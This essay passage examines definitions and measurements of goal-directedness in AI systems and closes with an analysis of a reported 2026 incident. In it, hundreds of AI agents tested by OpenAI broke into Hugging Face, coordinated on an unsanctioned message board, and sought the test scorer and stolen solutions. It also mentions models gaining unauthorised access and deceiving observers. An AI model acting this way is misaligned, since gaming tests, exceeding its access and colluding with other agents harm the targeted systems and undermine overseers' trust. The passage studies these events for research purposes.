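Most changes to the definition so far came from counterexamples, and none of the three described here required an experiment. The lucky rock was a reason to move from compression to adaptation, and the arbitrary labelling of mechanisms was a reason to move from adaptation to MEG. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* then added the adjustment for capability.

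Vanessa Kosoy has suggested that intuitions about simple cases do for philosophy what experimental data do for science. This is a fair defence of using the rock and the mouse as test cases. If a definition counts the rock as an agent, something is wrong with it, as with a theory whose predictions contradict experiment. But intuitions are useful as data only where people have them and agree. They help least with a language model that measures each block once and says it should have taken more measurements.

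GD was not strongly related to performance on the main tasks, so the distinction between ability and its use was needed to describe those eight models. If GD and performance had always risen together, the distinction would still have been logically sound, but it would not have helped describe the models. The maze experiment produced a different kind of result. Its model took the useless key at a rate that neither perfect pursuit of the exit nor a strong desire for keys would have predicted.

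Neither result made anyone change a definition of goal-directedness. When results were surprising, researchers suspected the model's learned associations or their own classifiers, or built a harder test. These responses were reasonable, but Cronbach and Meehl wanted evidence to be able to count against the concept as well as the test. The closest anyone came to revising the concept was changing "incoherence" to "error-incoherence", which followed an argument about what the formula meant.

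Evidence has therefore constrained claims about particular systems much more than the theory. For evidence to constrain the theory, two definitions would have to yield different predictions about the same trained system, and their proponents would have to say beforehand which result would make them give up their definition.

### Will the definitions mature into measurements?

Some researchers see the small experiments as an early stage. MacDermott and colleagues say their approach "may be amenable to scaling up using deep neural networks". Everitt and colleagues hope developers will use GD during training, either to make models more autonomous or to watch for risks. They claim to be able to define goal-directedness only for "tasks where we can define the relevant capabilities".

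Animal psychology is an encouraging precedent for these researchers. For decades, psychologists have distinguished goal-directed behaviour, which depends on the value of its outcome, from habits, which are quick and take little effort but are inflexible. One of their methods is *devaluation*. Suppose we feed a mouse cheese until it no longer wants any, then put it back between the doors. If it stops looking for cheese, it was acting for the sake of the outcome. If it keeps choosing the door with the smell, it was acting from habit.

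That experiment doesn't require a general theory of agency, and it can give different results for the same animal before and after long practice. It is much like the test for intentions, in which a tester guarantees an outcome and watches whether the system still acts. An optimist could reasonably say that the concept can already be tested against evidence in rats, and that research on AI systems is getting closer to that point.

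Xu and Rivera accept the aim of measuring goal-directedness but complain that the most rigorous definitions are "difficult to compute in real-world settings". Rajcic and Søgaard raise a more basic objection. They describe detecting goal-directedness as "probing for the presence of unspecified objectives", and they deny that the result is an objective measure.

Rohin Shah, who later worked on GD, had a different objection to the conceptual work. He wanted a definition in order to judge arguments about AI risk, and he doubted that one that matches what people mean by "goal" would reveal much about that risk. On this view, the best definition is whichever one makes the arguments work, and if none does, the arguments are in doubt. The usual reply is that nobody can survey every possible definition, so it is better to make the ordinary concept precise and check whether the arguments still hold.

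Another objection is that observed behaviour is the wrong place to start. Nobody can yet observe the future systems the arguments are about, and a deceptive one might behave well whenever people were watching. On this view, people need to know which kinds of training produce goals and how to change them. But they can't tell which training produced a goal unless they can recognise one in the trained system. Xu and Rivera's experiments with sparse training signals have this difficulty.

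People who write about AI risk broadly agree that a definition of goal-directedness should exclude utility functions made to fit any behaviour, and should help to explain and predict what a system does. They also expect goal-directed systems to adapt to new circumstances, pursue their goals efficiently and give weight to distant consequences. The measures are weakest on the last of these. MEG and GD don't distinguish a system that plans for years from one that is equally good at a short task, and Xu and Rivera's attempt to detect far-sighted planning failed in their toy environments. The goal drift test uses long runs, but a model can do well on it by repeating the same sensible trade every quarter.

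It seems right to be optimistic about narrow measurements but sceptical about a single scale of goal-directedness. A tester can already find out whether a model measures blocks less carefully when the measuring is part of a larger job. But there is no evidence yet that this carelessness, drift in a trading task and a preference for keys are degrees of the same property.

Standards of evidence matter more outside toy problems. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on whether AI systems scheme with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. By that standard, GPT-4's advice about aspirin is an anecdote. The GD results are better evidence because the researchers repeated each task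 and calculated what full effort would have achieved.

### Attributing motives after a real incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators then had to work out what the agents had been trying to achieve. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. About 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

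To study motive, the investigators had other AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour and tag every reason each one gave. Of the 100, 97 wanted access to, or information about, the program that scored their tests, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. A broader interest in shared resources appeared in 66, and 21 wanted to help other agents. When the AI readers had to pick one main motive, they chose the scoring program for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%.

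These are counts of stated reasons, not scores from a formal measure of goal-directedness. METR did not have time to check the tags closely and considered the two leading motives hard to tell apart. The AI readers were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. They often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and one described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. Having people independently tag a sample would have shown how much this affected the counts.

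Other investigations have used similar methods. Anthropic used an AI-driven search of roughly 141,000 transcripts to find cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. In separate case studies of misaligned behaviour, Anthropic gives rough frequencies but warns that it deliberately searched for interesting failures. It also partly tailored its scenarios to particular models, so differences between models may come from the search.

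The Hugging Face agents' behaviour gives some evidence that doesn't depend on what they wrote. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that their goal was to steal solutions to the test. But METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers their tasks required. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they carried on. This is a rough natural version of the test for intentions. The agents didn't stop once they could produce the answers, which supports METR's conclusion that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. The test isn't clean, because records of other attempts might also have shown them how to obtain an answer acceptably.

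A cleaner experiment would give new agents an accurate description of the scorer and test whether they still joined a simulated attack. METR had asked in July for the kind of access this would require. According to The Decoder, it wanted investigators to be able to run the models in similar situations, search their training data and test the effect of removing parts of it. But the investigators could not query the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

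OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives as one lesson that persistence "is valuable, but can amplify misalignment". A test like the falling tower would count persistence as a sign of goal-directedness, and the agents in the incident would probably have done well on it. Knowing that beforehand would have been useful, but it wouldn't have shown what their persistence would lead them to do.

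Deciding whose goal to measure would also be hard. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Such an agent would look weakly directed towards passing its own test but strongly directed towards helping the group. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

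No one appears to have published a MEG or GD score for a model released in 2026, and the existing formulas would have been hard to apply to this case. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. If a task is impossible to pass legitimately, an agent's best possible score is the same as a random agent's. MEG for legitimate success is then zero, as it is for the mouse that Rajcic and Søgaard put in a maze without cheese, and GD is zero divided by zero. To get a meaningful number, a tester would have to choose another target, such as how much the agents learned about the scorer. METR identified that target by having the transcripts read.
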